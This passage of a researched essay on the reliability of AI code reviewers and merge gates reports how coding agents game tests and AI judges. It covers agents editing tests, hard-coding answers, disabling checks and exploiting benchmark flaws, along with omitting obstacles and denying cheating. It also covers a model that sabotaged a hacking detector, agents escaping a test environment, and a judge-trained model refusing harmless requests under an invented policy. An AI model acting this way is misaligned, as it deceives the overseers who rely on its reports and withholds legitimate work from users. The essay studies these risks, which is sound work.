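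A reviewer that catches nine faults in ten therefore offers almost no protection over fifty rounds, and one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty overnight. The team's limit of three rounds helps a great deal, but the fault is still nearly three times as likely to get in over three rounds as in one. To keep that chance below 1% over fifty rounds, the reviewer could miss only about one fault in 5,000 each round.

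These figures are too pessimistic if the agent sometimes fixes the fault, which is the purpose of the loop. Let f be the chance that a rejection leads to a real fix. With no limit on rounds, and assuming that fixes stick and introduce nothing new, the fault gets through with probability

p / (p + f − pf)

If a single review misses a flaw 10% of the time (p) and half of rejections lead to a real fix (f), the loop eventually approves a flawed submission 18% of the time, nearly twice the miss rate of a single review. If only one rejection in five leads to a real fix, the figure is 36%. The loop is therefore most dangerous on problems the agent can't solve.

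The figures are also too pessimistic if the reviewer gives the same verdict every time. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) had GPT-4o grade the same short answers five times, and 95–97% of the answers received the same grade all five times, though many of those grades were wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer always misses 8% of faulty changes, always catches 88%, and is equally likely to pass or reject the remaining 4% in each review. It would miss 10% in a single review, and fifty rounds would raise that to only 12%.

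However, Su's judge was rereading identical text. An agent that reorganises a function or rewrites its description gives the reviewer new text each time, so the verdict may change even if the fault remains.

The table is too optimistic in treating each round as independent, because the agent learns from the reviewer's comments what the reviewer noticed. It can then remove the sign of a fault, such as a suspicious variable name or a failing example, and leave the fault in place. If that raises the fault's chance of passing review from 10% in the first round to 20% in the second and 30% in the third, about half of such faults will pass within three rounds.

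### How far optimisation helps before it hurts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimisation pressure on GPT-3 models at OpenAI. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model to score well with one of the small models, the proxy, and tracked its score from the large one, which they called gold.

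The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score R well, one for picking the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

R_best-of-n(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α describes how much the gold score gains from optimisation at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

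The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and its square root, d, is about 1.2 for 10 candidates, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, so a team choosing among 10 would still benefit from adding more. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

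Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. True quality can fall as the score rises only if the proxy has another kind of error, such as reliably overrating a type of answer that optimisation makes more common. Evidence that an AI reviewer is right on average doesn't rule out such errors.

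Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. Of the two language models tested, the one with 6 billion parameters did not make it worse than the one with 1.2 billion when optimised against the same proxy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that reward hacking becomes more serious as models improve, partly because capable models can reason about how someone will evaluate them. The experiment used GPT-3 models, which were poorly suited to testing that claim.

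*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Longer answers are known to win judges' approval, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

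Both studies treated a language model's score as the true one, and neither concerned code review, so a software team can't use their values of α and β to decide when to stop. Training has also moved towards tests and other automatic checks, which seem more objective than a reward model's score. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow, because they reward a result regardless of how the model reached it.

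### The objection to AI reviewers, and a reply

The case against relying on an AI reviewer's measured accuracy can now take the form of an argument:

1. Researchers measure an AI reviewer's miss rate on changes that nobody optimised to pass that reviewer.
2. In use, agents and engineers select, revise and sometimes train for its approval.
3. This favours every change that the reviewer approves, including faulty ones that it approves by mistake.
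4. The faulty changes that it sees in use are therefore more likely to be ones that it misses.
5. So its measured accuracy overstates its accuracy in use.

Premise 1 is true of the Linux kernel bugs and Django patches used to test AI reviewers, though the agents that wrote the Django patches may have had practice passing other evaluators. The calculations above support premise 2 and show how premise 3 can be true without any bad intent.

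The step to premise 4 is less secure, because optimisation also produces real fixes. If a missing check on the refund amount is easy to add, the agent can get approval fastest by adding it. An agent is more likely to get approval through a reviewer's mistake when the problem is hard, the requirements are unclear, or the reviewer's objection is easier to satisfy than the actual need. A low miss rate is therefore more trustworthy for routine bugs than for difficult changes, where people have the most reason to want protection.

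Even if the whole argument holds, AI review may still be worth having. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 changes start out faulty and the AI reviewer approves 30 of them on first review. Agents revise the other 70 and repair 60, and the reviewer then approves the remaining ten while they are still faulty. The shop merges 40 faulty changes, a third more than its managers would expect from a 30% miss rate but far fewer than the 100 it would merge without review. The danger is that managers will use the 30% figure to decide that nobody else needs to review the changes.

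A defender of AI reviewers can reply that a reviewer outside the training loop is under much less optimization pressure. If a coding model never trained on the reviewer's verdicts, it can't have learned that reviewer's errors over millions of attempts. Three rounds of comments or a choice among ten candidates is a weak search for those errors by comparison. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how penalising a model during training whenever an automated monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A company avoids that danger if it keeps its reviewer's verdicts out of training.

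This is a good reply to the claim that AI reviewers are bound to fail. It is a weaker defence of their published miss rates, because choosing among candidates, revising and tuning instructions can all tailor code to a reviewer without training the model. A company might also train its next coding model on records of which pull requests were merged, which would make the reviewer's decisions part of the training signal. The reply also assumes that what a model learns about one evaluator is of little use against another. That assumption fails if training has taught the model a general habit of working out what an evaluator rewards.

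### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this habit reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer, which may or may not lead to a hack. For example, a model that notices it could write the expected test answers into its code might do so if it decides the trick would work, or solve the problem properly if it decides a grader would catch it. Reward hacking can also happen without reward-seeking. A simple game-playing program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward. Meinke worries that a capable reward-seeker behaves well while it expects careful grading but may stop when it expects a grader to be absent or easy to fool.

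Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for studying how such habits spread. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait is a recurring feature of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader. The aim is to identify the pressures that make unwanted traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

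*Physics of RL* presents an earlier, simpler model and hypothesizes from it that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model divides an AI's attempts at tasks into those where it reasons about reward and those where it relies on a skill specific to the task. Reward-seeking spreads if it scores better from the start, or if the AI gets better at it fast enough to overtake the specific skill. The outcome also depends on how much of what the AI learns on one task transfers to others.

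Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 steps. If all the steps are on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 steps of training. If the steps are spread evenly over ten tasks, each task-specific trick gets 100, while a habit that carries over completely still gets 1,000. If half the learning carries over, the habit gets the equivalent of 550 steps on each task (100 from that task plus half of the other 900). In a coding model's training, learning the quirks of one project's tests helps with that project, but a habit of looking for what the checks will accept helps with all of them.

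In the simulations, reward-seeking could win even when it was very rare at first, if there were enough different tasks. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as direct skill. *Physics of RL* describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic. For instance, getting better at a task in the model doesn't improve the attempts that reason about reward. A commenter objected that the model ignores the resources skills require. Reward-seeking might win because it needs fewer resources than many separate skills to reach the same performance, or lose because it depends on those skills anyway. The commenter also noted that arithmetic probably carries over between tasks too, without being a form of reward-seeking. The same could be true of good programming. Varied training rewards any skill that is useful everywhere,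 so it could make an AI a more honest programmer as well as a better judge of graders.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment with versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Whether a coding model sides with a reviewer it didn't encounter in training may therefore depend on how its developer trained it, which a company buying the model usually can't inspect.

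## Evidence that AI systems exploit tests and AI judges

Coding agents sometimes pass tests without doing the work the tests are meant to check, and some language models trained to earn high scores from an AI judge have learned to fool it. Most experiments on this used programming tests or question answering rather than code review, so their relevance to AI reviewers that decide whether code gets merged depends on the details of each experiment.

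### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

An agent must have cheated if it passes tests that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 programming-contest problems so that they conflicted with the written instructions. For example, if the online shop's instructions call for a $15 refund but one test expects $16, an agent can pass only by changing the test or by writing code that breaks the instructions. Some tasks had one test with a wrong expected answer, as in this example, and others had tests that contradicted each other. The agents could edit the tests but were told not to. They were also told to stop and explain if they found a flawed test.

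GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected a wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests expected a wrong answer. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised particular test cases or gave different results for the same input.

Some of this behavior is less sinister than it looks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EVILGENIE* that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a developer would want if the instructions hadn't forbidden it. The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt cut its cheating only from 66% to 54%, but letting it hand a flawed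 task to a person cut the rate to 9%. That option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged over the models, and the cheating rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. A merge gate that returns rejected code for revision may well have the same effect, although an AI reviewer, unlike a test, explains its objections.

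Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones, perhaps because cheating in a complicated codebase still requires understanding it. But every task in the experiment was impossible, so this result only shows how readily agents cheat once they are stuck. In ordinary work, agents get stuck more often on hard problems, so they could still cheat more on them.

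In the experiment closest to code review, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read records of the agents' work and tried to pick out the cheating. They caught 86–89% of it on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. In one case, an agent had to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and said it was preserving "backward compatibility", and Opus accepted the explanation. An AI reviewer deciding whether to merge code might do the same, especially if it can't see the agent's earlier steps. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may catch more.

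### Cheating on problems that agents could solve

Gabor and colleagues looked for cheating on problems that mostly had an honest solution. They gave 154 hard contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem came in a folder with some of its tests and the script that ran them, and the agents could edit all of these files.

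Clear hacks were rare on the 145 problems with clear instructions. Codex wrote expected answers into its code once and Claude Code did so three times. Gemini edited the test script once, although its solution was correct. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of those, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern matters for code review. An AI reviewer that raises a false alarm also rejects sound code, so the agent has to satisfy the reviewer some other way.

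Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 30 of the 145 clear problems. One solution worked out small cases properly but returned zero for all large ones, guessing that zero was usually right. The researchers classed heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Twenty-four of the 30 failed the visible tests. The other six passed, and three of those also passed held-out tests that the agent had never seen. A refund function written this way could be right for nearly every order and wrong for the few large ones.

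The study compared three detectors: the held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an AI judge that read the problem and the submitted code. The judge did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 as the judge caught all the known hacks and raised one false alarm. Held-out tests added little. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but only seven of these were hacks. Of the other seven, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case.

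This is good news for AI reviewers, but it rests on very few cases. Codex and Claude Code, the agents whose work the judges assessed, hard-coded answers only four times on the clear problems, so a judge that caught all four could still miss up to about 50% of such hacks. The researchers also hand-checked mainly the submissions that a detector had flagged, so they would probably have counted a hack that fooled every detector as honest work. On the unclear problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks in which the code matched a faulty test. It hadn't seen the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake.

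Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be easier to detect in contest programs than in large codebases, and the monitor results in *ImpossibleBench* are consistent with that. A change to the shop's refund code is more like a SWE-bench task than a contest problem.

### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

Both experiments deliberately made cheating easy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, instead searched the records of evaluations it had already run for other reasons. An AI tool flagged suspicious cases, and people confirmed each successful one. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the account, count any exploit of a gap between a task's purpose and its design as cheating, whatever the model intended.

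| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or fitting code to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Looking up answers is a problem for a benchmark, but if someone has already fixed the shop's refund bug elsewhere, a company's agent should find that fix. The cases relevant to code review are those where the agent satisfied the grader without solving the problem, as when OpenAI's o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of correcting the data that made it fail. All five SWE-bench cases of this kind came from o4-mini, about 1% of its 498 tasks. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts of this kind were much more common. For example,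 several models edited the tests, but the grader restored them before scoring.

The rates are lower bounds, and later work suggests that some were far too low. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models to solve hacking puzzles and found that the models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore produced a pass in about 15% of all attempts, some fifty times the share that CAISI found on Cybench, although the two audits covered different models. Explicit warnings reduced cheating overall but increased it in four models.

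Researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to recognise cheating, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building shortcuts into its tasks in such a way that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The same method could work for code review, because a researcher would know which changes contained a hack without relying on a reviewer.

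### Weak points in the graders

Popular benchmarks have many weaknesses that let agents cheat. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to find and exploit flaws in a benchmark. It found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On nine of the benchmarks, it got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. SWE-bench's grader, for example, relies on test results from an environment that the agent's submission can alter.

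After one round of repairs, the original exploits mostly stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on those four. Other benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment, which small repairs couldn't change.

BenchJack was told to cheat and had access to the graders' code, so its success doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would find these flaws. But agents do sometimes exploit benchmarks unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the project's history. Such cases are another reason to treat SWE-bench scores with care, and Monperrus relies on those scores as evidence that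 agents can review code.

A merge gate has a similar weakness if agents can change the test configuration without a person's approval, as Claude Approvals allows by default. An AI reviewer might well notice a suspicious edit, since it would appear in the pull request, but the audit didn't test that. The audit also provides little evidence about AI judges, because nearly all of the ten benchmarks used tests or other programs for grading.

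### The best models now cheat rarely

Most of the agents in these experiments are more than a year old, and the best current ones appear to cheat much less. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that those two companies' models had the seven lowest rates. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives more of the figures in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), whose title means roughly the same.

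| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This table gives considerable support to the case for AI review. Cheating rates differ almost eightyfold between models, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of training agents for high scores, and a company can choose a model that rarely does it. Suppose one in ten of the shop's 10,000 changes a year gives the agent a chance to cheat. At Astra's rate, the agent would cheat on eight of them. If the AI reviewer missed 35% of those, about three would get through, far fewer than the ordinary bugs that any reviewer misses. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent would cheat on 628, and about 220 would get through.

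But the average, like StrongDM's satisfaction score, can hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company also can't infer one model's rate from that of another by the same developer.

Gray Swan also measures something broader than fooling an evaluator. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That is serious misconduct, but it doesn't show whether the agent could get bad code past a reviewer. Even a misconduct rate of zero wouldn't rule out faults that pass review while an agent revises its code in good faith.

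It is also unclear whether cheating on small tasks predicts cheating on important ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a warning that it does. A model might instead take more care when mistakes matter, or cheat more when the task is harder. Cheating has caused real damage at least once. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security evaluation.

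### Models trained to please an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues to study AI judges that supply the reward in training. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard to score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with reasoning before the score and others without. They then trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to score well with one of these judges.

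The gold score eventually fell with judges that didn't reason, as in the earlier experiment, and a larger judge only delayed the fall. It kept rising with reasoning judges, which looked like real improvement.

The researchers then read more than 100 answers from a version of Llama 3.1 trained with a reasoning judge. The model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own refusal, and it did this in every answer they read. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it answered that platform policy didn't allow it to write text. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

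A team that checks a weak reviewer against a stronger one could therefore conclude that the work is good because both approved it. Published agreement figures might not reveal the problem either. On ordinary answers, the best judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the small reasoning judge that produced the refusals (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Neither figure predicted what happened when a model trained against the judge.

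The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. This weakens the argument that a reviewer is fairly safe if it takes no part in training. But the researchers' two other trained models did less well on the benchmark.

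This particular trick wouldn't work well in software, since a refund function that doesn't exist fails every test. But a pull request description could still include an invented rule or a confident self-assessment alongside working code with a subtle fault, which tests are less likely to catch. The experiment doesn't show how often that would succeed.

*When the Judge Gets Played* describes a similar but unplanned case. Su was training small models to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was correct. In one of 16 training runs, a 4-billion-parameter model went from about 5% to about 95% judged accuracy within a few hundred steps, on questions it hadn't trained on. In a fixed sample of 150 answers at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model.

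The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of "key context". To check that the format was the cause, Su had GPT-4o restructure other models' answers in a similar format without changing their substance. The restructured answers scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher. The restructuring may have corrected a few answers by accident, which would explain part of the rise.

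GPT-4o was given the correct answer every time. An AI reviewer deciding whether to merge code usually has no answer key, so its task is harder. But 15 of the 16 runs showed nothing similar, and the problem never came back after Su gave the judge much shorter instructions. Su noticed it because a small model's accuracy had risen implausibly fast and there were reference answers to check against. If a coding agent's approval rate rose from 70% to 80% over several months, managers would probably take it for progress.

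### Motives, and how cheating spreads

Su's model had probably just repeated whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, by Højmark and colleagues, reports a July 2026 experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking. In a single training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions of the model sided more with the grader over users and developers. The released o3 had safety training, and newer models may behave differently. The result matters for code review if an agent treats the reviewer as another grader and puts the reviewer's approval ahead of what the company wants.

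Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves in other situations. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. After learning to cheat, the model became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and to feign good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector 12% of the time.

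If coding agents help to maintain the system that reviews their work, as they do at Anthropic, such sabotage could affect every later change. But the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks on which it could cheat. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely stopped the wider misconduct, though the model still learned to cheat. Ordinary safety training was less reliable, because it improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left problems when it worked as an agent.

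Cheating can spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, much as agents on a software team can read earlier pull requests. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted.

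Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. This is closer to a merge gate than the other experiments, and it suggests a risk of AI review that a miss rate doesn't measure. A reviewer can catch a hack but leave it in the project's history, where other agents can find it. However, Vaid measured only whether agents cheated, not whether a reviewer caught the copies. A reviewer that had rejected the first cheat might reject the copies for the same reason.

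Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents moved to a different problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat on the earlier problem, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record there. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company running hundreds of agents on one codebase therefore shouldn't assume that each agent will cheat independently, at the low rate measured for an agent working alone.

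### What agents leave out

An AI reviewer relies partly on what the coding agent reports about its own work, and the newest models' reports are not clearly more reliable. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

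Such an omission isn't necessarily a hack, because the agent may gain nothing from it, but it deprives the reviewer of a warning. If the shop's agent couldn't find the file of gift-card rules and wrote the refund function without it, the function may still look complete. Any reviewer would know where to look if the description mentioned the missing file. Astra also has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so a model can cheat rarely and still leave out things a reviewer needs to know.

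Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting them to cheat, and used an AI monitor to look for rule-breaking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five broke the rules and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Those tasks involved attacking computer systems, and agents may be more candid about ordinary programming.

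### An experiment on the merge gate itself

A direct test would keep one AI reviewer fixed and vary how hard agents work to satisfy it. The agents would work on real programming tasks, with correct behaviour defined by hidden tests that people had checked. One group of agents would submit each change once. Another would revise each change in response to the reviewer's comments until the reviewer approved it or the agent reached a set limit. A third would make as many new attempts as the second without seeing any comments, to separate the effect of the comments from the luck of repeated tries. The researchers would then compare how many faulty changes each group got approved.

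They would also have to account for revision removing the easy faults. The remaining faults may be harder for any reviewer to spot, which would raise the miss rate even if no agent had exploited anything. To control for this, fresh runs of the reviewer could judge the first and last versions of every change that still had the same fault after revision. If the reviewer missed the fault in 30% of first versions and 50% of last versions, the revisions had made it harder to see.

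The experiment would be feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, at the usual significance level, requires about 360 faulty changes per group. If one change in six is faulty, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, each group needs roughly 2,200 changes, less than a tenth of what Anthropic merged on its busiest day. Adding a group of agents that practised on a different reviewer would show whether what they learn carries over. Human reviewers could also review the final versions, to test whether code revised to satisfy an AI gets past people too.

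## Whether several AI reviewers make independent mistakes

A single AI reviewer can miss a large share of defects. Monperrus's main answer is to run several reviewers, possibly with different models and prompts, and merge a change only if they agree. If each reviewer misses 10% of defects and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss a given defect only 0.1% of the time. But their errors may be correlated, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and then the second and third reviewers add much less protection.

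### The mathematics of shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the versions could fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

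Their model carries over to code review. Let θ be the difficulty of a defect, meaning the chance that a reviewer picked at random misses it. Two reviewers picked independently both miss that defect with probability θ². Averaged over all defects, this gives

P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the figure we would get if the reviewers' misses were independent. The variance can't be negative, so the true figure is at least that high. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two are equal only if every case is equally hard, so choosing reviewers independently doesn't make their misses independent.

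Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of defects overall, including 5% that no reviewer can detect. Each must then miss about 5.3% of the rest (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10). The variance of θ, the probability that a reviewer misses a given defect, is 4.3%. Two reviewers therefore both miss 1% + 4.3% = 5.3% of defects, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with 5% invisible |
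|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 5.00% |

If 200 of the online shop's changes each year are defective, three independent reviewers would let one defect through every five years. With the shared blind spot, they would let through ten every year. Each reviewer's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so the shop can't find out which case it is in from a benchmark that tests reviewers one at a time. It would have to run all three on the same known defects and count how many they all missed.

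Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each one flags 10% of correct changes, independently of the others, and any flag blocks a merge, three reviewers will block 27% of correct changes. Majority voting reduces this, but it is more likely than a single reviewer to miss defects that most reviewers would miss. If 60% of reviewers would miss a defect, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%.

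### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

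The researchers then ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students came from two universities, but the shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson caution that the result covers one small problem, and that several versions may still be better than one, though less reliable than if they failed independently.

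Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using AI agents. They gave the same specification to 23 models in five agent systems, each working in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, at least two of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

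Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still reduced errors. The average program failed 387 times, while the average majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program caused 56% of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. A company could get that part of the benefit by testing its reviewers and dropping the worst.

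Both experiments studied writing programs, not reviewing them. They are relevant to review because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake as the author may not notice it.

### Correlated errors in language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. So as AI reviewers improve, the defects they miss may overlap more, even though each reviewer misses fewer.

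Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from extra members. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

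All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of such questions would be less than one in the whole set. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member on any of the three sets of questions.

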